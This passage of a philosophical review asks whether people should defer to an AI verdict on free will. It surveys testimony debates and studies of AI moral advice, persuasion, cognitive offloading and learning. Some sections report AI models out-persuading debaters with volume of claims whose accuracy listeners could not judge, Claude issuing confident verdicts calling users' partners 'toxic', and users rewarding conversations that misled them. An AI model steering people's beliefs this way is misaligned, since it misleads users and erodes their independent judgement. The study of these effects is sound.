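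Allen tentatively suggests that philosophers should not aim at true belief. They disagree for decades without thinking one another irrational, partly because they differ in temperament and taste. He thinks each may be trying to make sense of the world in a way that satisfies people with similar sensibilities. This would explain why another person's verdict is no use to us. But it fits badly with our example, because if an AI could reliably find out whether we are free, philosophers would have much less reason to give up on truth.

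On the other side, *The puzzle of philosophical testimony* (2020) argues that each supposed rule against believing philosophical claims on trust is implausible, allows such belief, or is only a rule of the discipline. A student who wrote "the AI says so" in an essay on free will would deserve to fail, but the failing grade would not show that her belief was unjustified.

The arguments from the moral debate apply to some philosophical questions more than others. Hills's point about moral worth hardly applies to whether the world had a beginning, because nobody acts well or badly on the answer, and Enoch's point about risk does not apply either. Both apply to free will, because a judge who punishes a man because he supposedly deserves it may do him a serious wrong if nobody deserves anything. Whether God exists also affects how people should live, and deference on that question is common. Millions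 of believers rely on a scripture or a church and would not accept that this makes their faith defective.

Understanding also matters for all three questions, and perhaps more in metaphysics than in ethics. We need moral answers in order to act, even if we do not understand them. Most people who wonder whether the world had a beginning have no use for the answer except to understand it. *The Puzzle of Philosophical Testimony and the Place of Understanding in Philosophy* (Gaultier, 2025) uses the central place of understanding in philosophy to explain why we react to philosophical testimony as we do. On that view, the AI's verdict tells us which side won the argument without giving us the understanding we wanted.

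### Whether there is any testimony to accept

All of this assumes that the AI's answer means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's answer does not. Their first premise is that words have meaning on a given occasion only because of the speaker's intentions. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which one the speaker had in mind. They extend this to all words, since any mark or sound could have meant something else. Their second premise is that language models do not have such intentions. It follows that a model asserts nothing, so its output is not testimony.

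Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a language model's output to a trail that an ant leaves in the sand, which happens to look like an English sentence. Readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge this way. If someone asks a model to name a flying mammal and it outputs "a bat", she will take it to mean the animal, because only that reading answers her question.

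Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have suggested that a model's output could get its meaning from the human text it learned from, as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopier preserves a text, while a model produces new ones. They add that if people had written the same strings of words but meant something different by them, the model would have learned the same thing. But a photocopier would also have produced the same copy, and they agree that photocopies have meaning, so this cannot be enough to make the model's output meaningless. The remaining dispute is whether meaning survives when a system recombines other people's words instead of copying them.

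Even if they are right, we might still have reason to believe that the will is not free. We believe a thermometer's reading because the thermometer is reliable, even though it does not intend anything. But their argument makes the ambiguity of "free" a bigger problem. When a human philosopher denies free will, there is usually a fact about which kind of freedom she means, even if she never tells us. If the AI means nothing, there is no such fact, and unlike in the bat example, the question does not settle which meaning applies. We could ask the AI follow-up questions, but we would have to interpret those answers too.

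### Advisers that answer and assistants that ask

Designers could also build a system that requires less deference, or none. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" in 2018. The user tells it which moral principles she accepts. It then gathers the relevant facts, applies her principles more consistently and with less bias than she could, and advises her on what to do.

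Howell would call this derivative deference. In his example, a man's parents want to know if they were good parents, and he asks a priest whether to lie to them. The man believes both in honesty and in honouring his parents, and the priest uses the man's own values to work out which matters more in this case. Howell finds this less troubling than taking the values themselves from the priest. The philosophical version would be an adviser that worked out what your own assumptions imply about free will. The AI in our example does more, since its answer is meant to be true whatever you assume.

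Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that a user of the moral adviser does too little of the thinking. They proposed a Socratic assistant that would question her, supply facts, ask her to clarify her terms, point out gaps in her logic and remind her of her limitations. She would draw the conclusion herself. If she raised free will, the assistant might ask whether she thinks the heroin addict is free, and whether her answer fits what she said about the sleepwalker. It could do this without a correct answer to whether anyone is free, so developers could build a useful one long before they could build an AI that answers such questions reliably.

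But in our example nobody can follow the reasons, so no series of questions could bring her to understand them. A Socratic assistant that had the answer would have to withhold it or steer her towards it with weaker arguments. Steering would not be difficult. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates uses almost nothing but questions to get an uneducated boy to work out how to double the area of a square, and many readers have noticed how much of the answer the questions give away. Someone who reaches a conclusion this way may feel more certain that it is her own than if she had taken the assistant's word for it.

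*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that moral testimony is not suspicious when speaker and hearer cooperate. As a middle course, an AI could give its verdict openly and then help the user understand the reasons as fully as she can. She would at least know the limits of her understanding.

### Losing skills and gaining tools

The American philosopher Shannon Vallor gives a reason to keep making moral judgements ourselves even if a machine would make them better. In a 2015 paper on moral deskilling, she holds, following Aristotle, that people acquire moral skill by making decisions and seeing how they turn out. Machines have already taken over tasks through which factory workers learned their crafts. Vallor warns that people may lose moral skill in a similar way, for example if robots take over caring for the sick and elderly, work that teaches people patience and sympathy.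 She also thinks technology could improve our moral skills if people designed it to do so.

Few people practise the metaphysics of free will, so few would lose that skill by relying on an AI. But everyone sometimes has to decide whether a friend who forgot a promise was careless or exhausted, and whether exhaustion would excuse him. If we asked an AI every time, we might get better verdicts for years but become worse at judging for ourselves, which would make it harder to notice when the AI was wrong. This could happen, but experiments are needed to show how far it does.

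In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros argue that philosophers have an obligation, which other duties can outweigh, to help develop AI tools for philosophy now and to use them when they are ready. They think AI could do as much for philosophy as writing did, and ask readers to imagine how badly off philosophers would be if every book and article vanished. They argue that AI tools would help philosophers find alternatives to their positions, detect errors and construct arguments, so philosophers who used them would probably arrive at more truths. They also hold that philosophers should put effort into a method in proportion to the progress they can make with it.

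The comparison with writing also fits Vallor's argument. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warns that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. The king was probably right about memory, but few people would give up writing to improve theirs.

The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests, because Clay and Ontiveros want tools for human philosophers and explicitly set aside machines that do philosophy themselves. They describe systems that summarise the literature, show how positions are connected, answer as a follower of Plato might, or put arguments into formal logic. A philosopher who used one to find the strongest objection to her view of free will would still have to answer the objection herself.

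Their definition of progress is less cautious. They count philosophy as progressing when philosophers gain more knowledge of philosophical truths or get closer to it. By that definition, if people can gain knowledge from a reliable source without understanding it, philosophy would make one of the greatest advances in its history when philosophers took the AI's word about free will. For Hills, those philosophers would still lack understanding, which matters most.

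### The Long Self-Correction

Wei Dai worries about what happens if humanity as a whole, rather than a single user, relies on AI. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post from July 2026, he argues that people are too flawed to build or oversee very powerful AI, or even to serve as the model for its values. The flaws he lists include that people are bad at philosophy, do not realise how bad they are despite the evidence, and are easily misled by flattery and plausible philosophical arguments. His examples of such arguments are Ayn Rand's Objectivism and the dialectical materialism of Marxist states.

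Dai is responding partly to the idea of a Long Reflection, a period in which humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe and then think carefully before doing anything irreversible. He thinks the name suggests that we lack only time to think, a problem that an aligned AI (one that sincerely tries to do what we want) could solve by helping us think or by thinking for us. Dai denies that this would be enough. People who judge arguments poorly will also judge poorly which machine to trust and when to stop checking it. He hopes that the moral and philosophical progress humans have somehow made over a very long time will continue, if nobody gains the power to derail it permanently.

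The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped develop the idea of the Long Reflection, replied in the discussion that he agreed with so much of this that he saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He had always expected humanity to improve its abilities during the reflection. But he was not fully convinced, and was unsure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. He was also more optimistic, because people have made great progress over three thousand years, often when very few were free to think about these questions. He expects them to succeed if they avoid the traps and have enough time, ideally thousands of years. He would want them to do this before anyone builds a superintelligence, using narrower tools such as Wikipedia and theorem provers.

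Ord and Dai disagree about what should come first. Ord would first remove the dangers that could end the process, and then reflect. Dai thinks humanity will not be secure until it has largely corrected itself, because overconfident people may stop reflecting too early or settle on the wrong answer. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

Ord's doubt about the phrase is reasonable, since we have no better philosophers to compare ourselves with, but free will gives the phrase one clear sense. If the AI in our example is right that we have no free will, the large majority of philosophers who believe in it are wrong about one of the oldest questions in their subject. If the AI is wrong, the minority who deny free will are mistaken, and so are either the compatibilists or the libertarians, who cannot both be right.

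Dai's argument implies that if people are easily led by plausible arguments, a Socratic assistant may do them as much harm as an adviser that gives verdicts. A commenter on his post argues that moral progress seems to come from ideas spreading among many people who have different blind spots and correct one another. A few AI systems with very similar outputs could come to dominate that exchange, whatever their design. If every user asked the same model about free will, a philosopher who would otherwise have found a flaw in its view might never look for one.

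### The cost of refusing

Waiting may also harm other people, such as a prisoner serving a sentence that only free will could justify, even though Ord has calculated that humanity could wait for up to millions of years before losing an appreciable share of its future. If we could learn now from a reliable AI that nobody deserves to suffer, but spent the next thousand years working it out for ourselves, everyone we punished in the meantime would have suffered so that we could gain that understanding.

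Relying on our own judgement is not safe either. Even Aristotle, one of the most able philosophers in history, defended slavery. An Athenian who freed his slaves because a wiser person told him to would have lacked moral understanding, but his slaves would have been much better off. Howell accepts that people should perhaps almost always defer when they cannot get moral knowledge any other way without substantial sacrifice, although it would have been better not to need to.

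These examples are persuasive because we already know that slavery is wrong, so we know which adviser to believe. A slave owner in Athens could have found many respected advisers to tell him that slavery was acceptable. The case for deference is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the adviser is reliable. Where that evidence is weak, the judge can still act partly on the advice. She might choose a sentence she could defend whether or not the prisoner acted freely, such as one that protects the public and makes him suffer no more than that requires.

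Anthropic asks its Claude models, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting their own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all the same way could affect society far more than one person doing so. Anthropic accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn programming. OpenAI tells its models, in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, and generally to present the main perspectives on contested questions.

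These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model may not always follow them. They are sensible while nobody can show that a model's opinion about free will is worth more than anyone else's. But under these rules, the AI in our example might give a user who asked about free will a fair summary of the three main positions, even though it had reliable grounds for rejecting two of them. Anthropic's constitution also requires honesty, so if she asked the AI directly what it had concluded, it should presumably tell her and add that nobody else could check its reasons.

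## Experiments on people who reason with AI help

Hills and Howell disagree with Enoch about whether people should take moral claims on trust. Experiments can show how readily people do so and whether they notice. Researchers don't need to know which moral view is true to study this, because they can give different people opposite advice and compare the results. These experiments come fairly close to Kant's questions, since nobody has a set of correct answers to moral dilemmas either.

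### Advice about a runaway trolley

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran an experiment that they reported in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023). They asked the chatbot several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each participant one of these answers and asked for a judgment on one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the second, the way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of the switch and disapprove of the push.

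Participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if they had read an argument for it than if they had read one against it. In the bridge version, the advice changed which answer the majority gave. The advice had almost the same effect whether the researchers said it came from ChatGPT or from an unnamed moral adviser.

When asked if they would have given the same answer without advice, 80% of participants said they would. But the answers participants thought they would have given without advice still differed depending on which advice they had read. Because the advice was randomly assigned, those answers should have matched across the groups if everyone had correctly judged how the advice affected them.

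The experiment has two weaknesses. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance, but the results describe only attentive readers, and the rule could distort the comparison if one kind of advice was easier to remember. The experiment also had no group without advice, so we can't tell how much each kind of advice influenced people.

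The chatbot in that experiment is long out of date, but later studies have found similar effects. In two studies with 1,925 people in total, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as expert advice did, though it did not sway every decision, particularly those based on negative emotions. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged trolley dilemmas and then read a model's arguments for the opposite view. After reading them, 32% reversed their judgement in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version. Some of them might have changed their answer anyway if asked a second time.

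People follow this advice even though many say they don't trust it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice. The distrust may also be fading. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred the AI's advice in 27% of dilemmas at first and in 47% after seeing how good it was. The figure was 53.7% when they did not know which advice came from the AI.

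### Advice with and without reasons

A person who changes her mind after reading an argument may have understood it, or she may just have accepted its conclusion. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to find out which happens, using everyday dilemmas such as whether someone may break a promise to sell his uncle an old laptop for $200 when he finds he could get $300 online.

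In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences advising them either to keep such promises or to take the selfish option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points closer to the selfish end of a 100-point scale. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the advice had no more effect when attributed to the philosopher.

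In the second experiment, 490 people asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems before it advised them on a dilemma. It gave half of them sensible answers and the rest nonsense, such as telling one person whose teammates were not doing their share to choose an anthem for the project and buy three kinds of potted plant. The people who got nonsense rated AdviceAI far lower, but its sensible-sounding advice about the dilemma shifted their views about as much as it shifted the others'.

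The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the advice. Everyone read a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group also got plausible reasons, another got only a restatement of the dilemma, and the last got absurd reasons, such as that a laptop might become sentient and resent the low price. Without reasons, the recommendation moved people about 7 points towards selfishness. Adding plausible reasons did not increase the shift, and absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a trolley experiment in which reasons also made no difference.

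This is probably too pessimistic about reasons in general. The plausible reasons were that an extra $100 would be useful and that the uncle would understand, which most people would have thought of themselves. The experiment does not test reasons that present a new case, such as Locke's man in the locked room, which may change someone's mind about free will when she first hears of it.

The second experiment raises a harder problem for defenders of deference. Enoch's argument applies only when the adviser is more likely to be right than we are, so people who defer need to track how reliable an adviser has been. Participants noticed that AdviceAI had produced nonsense minutes earlier, but this had no detectable effect on how far they followed its advice.

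### Chatbots with a moral theory

The advice in these experiments was a few sentences long, but in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people had conversations with one of two chatbots built on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules that nobody may break, and the other argued as a utilitarian, judging actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

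Half of the dilemmas set a harmful act against a larger benefit, so a utilitarian would accept the harm and a strict follower of rules would refuse. In the other half the harm did too little good to justify it, so both would refuse. If a person rejects a share *i* of the harms in the first half and a share *c* in the second, the method gives two scores:

- utilitarian inclination: U = c − i
- rule-based inclination: D = i / (1 − U)

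Someone who rejects nine of the ten less useful harms and five of the ten more useful ones has a utilitarian score of U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a rule-attachment score of D = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. Because these are separate scores, a person's utilitarian score can rise without their rule-attachment score falling.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on D than before, and those who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored higher on U. Each group's score on the other measure stayed about the same. The differences between the two groups were large immediately afterwards, at 0.90 standard deviations on D and 0.98 on U, but had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later.

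Lyu and colleagues think participants had internalised the arguments. But the last test used dilemmas the participants had already discussed, so they may have remembered their conclusions about each one without adopting a general principle.

A second experiment partly addresses this. In it, 274 Americans answered questions about 11 public policies, including abortion, compulsory vaccination and gun control. The rule-based chatbot raised people's D scores, and people with higher D scores were less willing to support a new policy. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. This is only indirect evidence that the conversations changed anyone's politics. Although participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, those with high D scores may differ from the rest in other ways that affect their views on the policies.

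Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that a chatbot could make people stricter or more lenient. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for a lower rating when a participant's was above five and a higher one when it was below five. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Neither set of ratings had moved back two weeks later.

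However, people who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the next time, with or without a chatbot. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Their main comparison can't, because it averages high and low ratings of other scenarios, so drifts in opposite directions would cancel. Only 26 people had low ratings for the chatbot to raise. Lyu and colleagues' results are more convincing because they assigned people to the chatbots at random.

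### AI against champion debaters

The largest experiments on persuasion concern politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated how far they agreed with a policy for the UK, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

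The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

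The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the debaters did after extra coaching. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

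Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. People also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who heard false claims felt they had learned as much as people who heard true ones.

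In the fourth experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. These results are reassuring about a single conversation, but people who use AI every day have many conversations with it.

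The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them by giving information. The AI's advantage might be smaller on free will, where there are fewer facts to cite. But listeners would be even less likely to catch a mistake, because they could check so few of its claims.

### What being persuaded is worth

If an AI argues that we have free will and I find myself convinced, I may take that as a sign that it is right. How much of a sign it is depends on whether the AI could have convinced me just as easily if it were wrong. In terms of odds, the rule is:

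odds afterwards = odds before × P(convinced | true) / P(convinced | false)

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose an AI could win over 48% of doubters to any view, true or false. The ratio of its success rate when right to its success rate when wrong would be 0.48/0.48 = 1, so being convinced should not change anyone's odds that the view is true. Now suppose people can check the facts, and half of those the AI would otherwise have misled do so and catch the mistake. The AI then convinces only 24% of doubters when it is wrong. The ratio is 0.48/0.24 = 2, so being convinced doubles the odds that the view is true.

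Because no one can look up the answer to the free will question, AI may be about as likely to persuade people of a false view as of a true one. It could even be more likely to persuade them of the false view if that view is easier to argue for. Lyu and colleagues' participants became more attached to rules or to consequences depending on which chatbot they happened to get. They could have worked out from this change which chatbot they had used, but not which moral theory is true.

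AI can persuade people of true things too. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work by Costello in which AI convinced people of conspiracy theories. We can tell that the first conversations did good and the later ones did harm because we have evidence about the conspiracies that doesn't come from the AI.

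Participants in Lyu's and Hackenburg's experiments heard only one side. In Khan and colleagues' debates, an opponent could challenge anything misleading. A second AI arguing the opposite case would help in philosophy too, since it could point out bad inferences and omitted objections even when no text settles the question.

If the AI gives a person a valid argument from premises she already had reason to accept, she has a reason to believe the conclusion, however persuasive the AI is in general. She still has to assess the argument itself, because feeling convinced by it doesn't show that it is good.

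### Accepting wrong answers

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure how often people fail to assess what an AI tells them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot to consult. The study included 1,372 participants and over 9,500 trials, according to Ars Technica's report, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

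Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people hand a mental task to a tool, as they do when they write down a phone number. Shaw and Nave use the narrower term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation.

People who often accept an AI's wrong answers may still be behaving reasonably. For example, a person might get half of a set of puzzles right alone and have an AI that gets nine out of ten right. If she always copies its answer, she accepts every one of its mistakes but raises her score from 50% to 90%. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the chatbot in these experiments used GPT-4o, which many participants may have known from experience to be good at such problems.

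The same defence does not work for free will or God, where an AI has no such record for people to rely on.

### Practice in school mathematics

Copying answers may raise a student's score at first but lower it later. The clearest evidence comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned about 50 classes to practise with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that acted as a tutor, or with no AI.

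The students then took a test without help. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the tutor, which gave hints without giving away the answer, solved 127% more of the practice problems than students without AI and scored about the same on the test.

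Bastani and colleagues attribute the result to students using the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students with AI help overestimated how much they had learned. Krügel and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake when they thought the advice had not influenced them.

The tutor result shows that a designer can remove most of the harm by making the AI withhold answers. The students' practice scores more than doubled, but the result does not show that the AI taught them anything extra. Someone who had measured only practice would have concluded that the tutor greatly improved learning.

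Comparisons outside an experiment can't establish this kind of effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored much higher on assignments that allowed AI than on supervised exams that did not. It warns that assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap may have little to do with AI. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the evidence, concludes that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance. Microsoft sells such tools, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the harm.

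Like the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed, Bastani and colleagues' tutor makes users do the reasoning themselves. But a mathematics tutor's hints lead towards an answer that a teacher can check, while hints about free will can lead only towards a view that somebody has chosen or a clearer grasp of the alternatives. The experiment doesn't show whether students would learn as much from hints about free will as from hints about mathematics.

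### Essays and brain recordings

Writing an essay is closer to philosophical work than solving equations is. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. Each person stayed in the same group for three sessions. In a fourth session, 18 of them switched, either from ChatGPT to no tool or from no tool to ChatGPT.

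The ChatGPT group had the weakest brain connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. When they later wrote without help, these differences did not disappear completely. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt", meaning that people save effort now but think less well later.

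The study attracted much attention and some detailed criticism. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that it needed about 159 participants for reliable results. The fourth session, the only evidence about what happens when people stop using ChatGPT, had 18 people divided between two groups. The researchers also limited themselves to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how they chose them, and with so many tests some differences will look significant by chance.

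Stanković and colleagues also question what the brain recordings mean. The study counted connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, and a group with fewer of these does not necessarily have less brain activity overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of them than the people who wrote unaided. Even if connectivity was lower in the ChatGPT group, that may be because people were less motivated or used a different strategy.

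The results of the quotation test have a simpler explanation than cognitive debt. People remember sentences they wrote better than sentences a chatbot wrote for them, and understandably feel that such an essay is not entirely theirs. Stanković and colleagues add that reciting a sentence is a poor test of learning, and that asking whether people understood their own argument would be more relevant. Kosmyna and colleagues did ask participants about their arguments but did not report the results, which would have been the most interesting ones for philosophy.

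### Practising against an AI

Some evidence points the other way. Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of their elite debaters back and gave them about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and ask what the AI would have said at any point. In new conversations without the AI's help, they made 54% more checkable claims than before, so they had learned something from the tool. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which may have been chance. The study had no comparison group that practised for as long without the AI.

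Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues, which reports that conversation with an AI also increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet themselves. This finding and the coaching result fit the mathematics experiment, in that an AI seems to do least harm when people use it to prepare for work they then do alone.

For philosophy, the biggest limitation of these experiments is that they are short. Krügel and colleagues' experiment took about five minutes, and half of the political conversations in Hackenburg's experiments lasted 14 minutes or less. The long follow-ups in Hackenburg's and Lyu's studies show how long the effect of a short exposure lasts, not what a long exposure does. *Robots in the moral loop*, which studies military decisions, similarly criticizes research on moral advice from machines for relying mostly on one-off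 laboratory encounters. Kosmyna's sessions were spread over four months, but in each one participants wrote a separate short essay under time pressure.

No one in these experiments worked on one philosophical question for months. A person who thinks about free will for that long reads replies to her first idea, gives it up, returns to it in a different form and gradually changes what she counts as a good objection. An AI might speed up this process by supplying objections she would have taken years to find, or stop it by giving her a finished position in the first week. A 14-minute experiment is too short to show which of these happens.

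A trial to test whether AI help makes students better at philosophy would not be hard to design. A university could randomly assign philosophy students to spend a term with an AI that answers their questions, an AI that only asks them questions, or no AI. At the end, each student would write objections to an unfamiliar argument without help, and examiners who did not know which group the student was in would grade them. Cooper and colleagues' raters largely agreed on grades of this kind, so the trial could measure improvement without first settling questions such as whether the will is free.

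## Studies of everyday use

Most of the experiments lasted minutes or weeks, but many people have now used AI almost daily for years. Surveys, company records and hospital statistics cover this ordinary use, but they lack the random assignment that let Bastani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot caused their students' lower scores.

### Surveys of users

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks they had done with it and reported thinking critically in 555 (59%). People were less likely to report thinking critically about a task when they were more confident that the AI could do it, and more likely when they were more confident in their own ability.

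The survey can't show that trust in AI makes people careless, though it may. An easy task, such as rewording an email, gives a worker good reason to trust the AI and little to think about. Checking could also affect trust, since someone who checks an AI's answers will find mistakes and trust it less. Participants were also describing their own thinking, which people do badly. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused putting less effort into the task with thinking less critically, often when they were happy with the AI's answer.

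The survey is more useful for showing how people check an AI's work. Of the 319 participants, 125 mentioned objective tests, such as whether a program ran, and 114 compared the answer with outside sources. Another 77 relied on standards that take more judgement, such as whether the ideas followed logically. Someone who asked an AI whether the will is free would have to depend mainly on this last kind of check.

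In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the UK, recruited through social media. Those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, which Gerlich attributes to cognitive offloading. But the paper gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, and both cannot be right for the same two measures in the same people. AI use would statistically account for 24% of the variation in scores (0.49²) if the first figure is right, and 46% if the second is.

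Gerlich later replaced a table that had duplicated another, and said in the *Correction* (2025) that his conclusions were unaffected. The new table still has the same figures for education as the table it had duplicated, although one covers critical thinking scores and the other covers how often people do things that require deep thought. I would not rely on the size of any effect in this paper.

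Even a reliable correlation would not establish the cause. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, and the younger participants, who used it most, may have scored lower for other reasons. Gerlich calculates that about 60% of the effect of AI use on critical thinking passes through cognitive offloading (0.25 of 0.42). That calculation assumes that AI use comes first, offloading second and poorer thinking last, but the survey measured all three at once. To find out the order, researchers would have to test the same people before and after they started using AI.

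### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined what people actually typed. They had AI models rate 1.5 million conversations between Claude and its users from one week in December 2025. The study calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals whether any of this has happened, so the raters mostly looked for the potential for it:

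- Reality distortion: the AI could lead the user to false beliefs. In severe cases it confirms a delusion or makes something up.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements over to the AI. In severe cases she does so systematically, saying for example that she trusts only its ethical guidance.
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to her husband during a quarrel. In severe cases she does this in many parts of her life.

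Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for value judgement distortion was rarer, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. With moderate cases and all three types included, the rate varied by subject. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, 5% for society and culture, and under 1% for software.

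When people left value judgements to Claude, they typically asked whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave confident verdicts, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely argued. The raters found no conversation in that week where Claude had clearly overridden someone's values. But they could detect this only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who had fully adopted the AI's values and felt no regret.

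Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. The share was below average for conversations with signs that the AI had distorted the user's actions or value judgements, probably because those signs often included regret. The high ratings are a serious problem for any plan to train a philosophical AI on users' approval, because users who have been misled don't know it when they rate a conversation.

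The danger may be smaller in practice, because developers do not train on raw ratings alone. The study tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which replies are helpful, honest and harmless. On 360 artificial prompts, using this model's predictions to choose replies did not much change the rate of disempowering replies.

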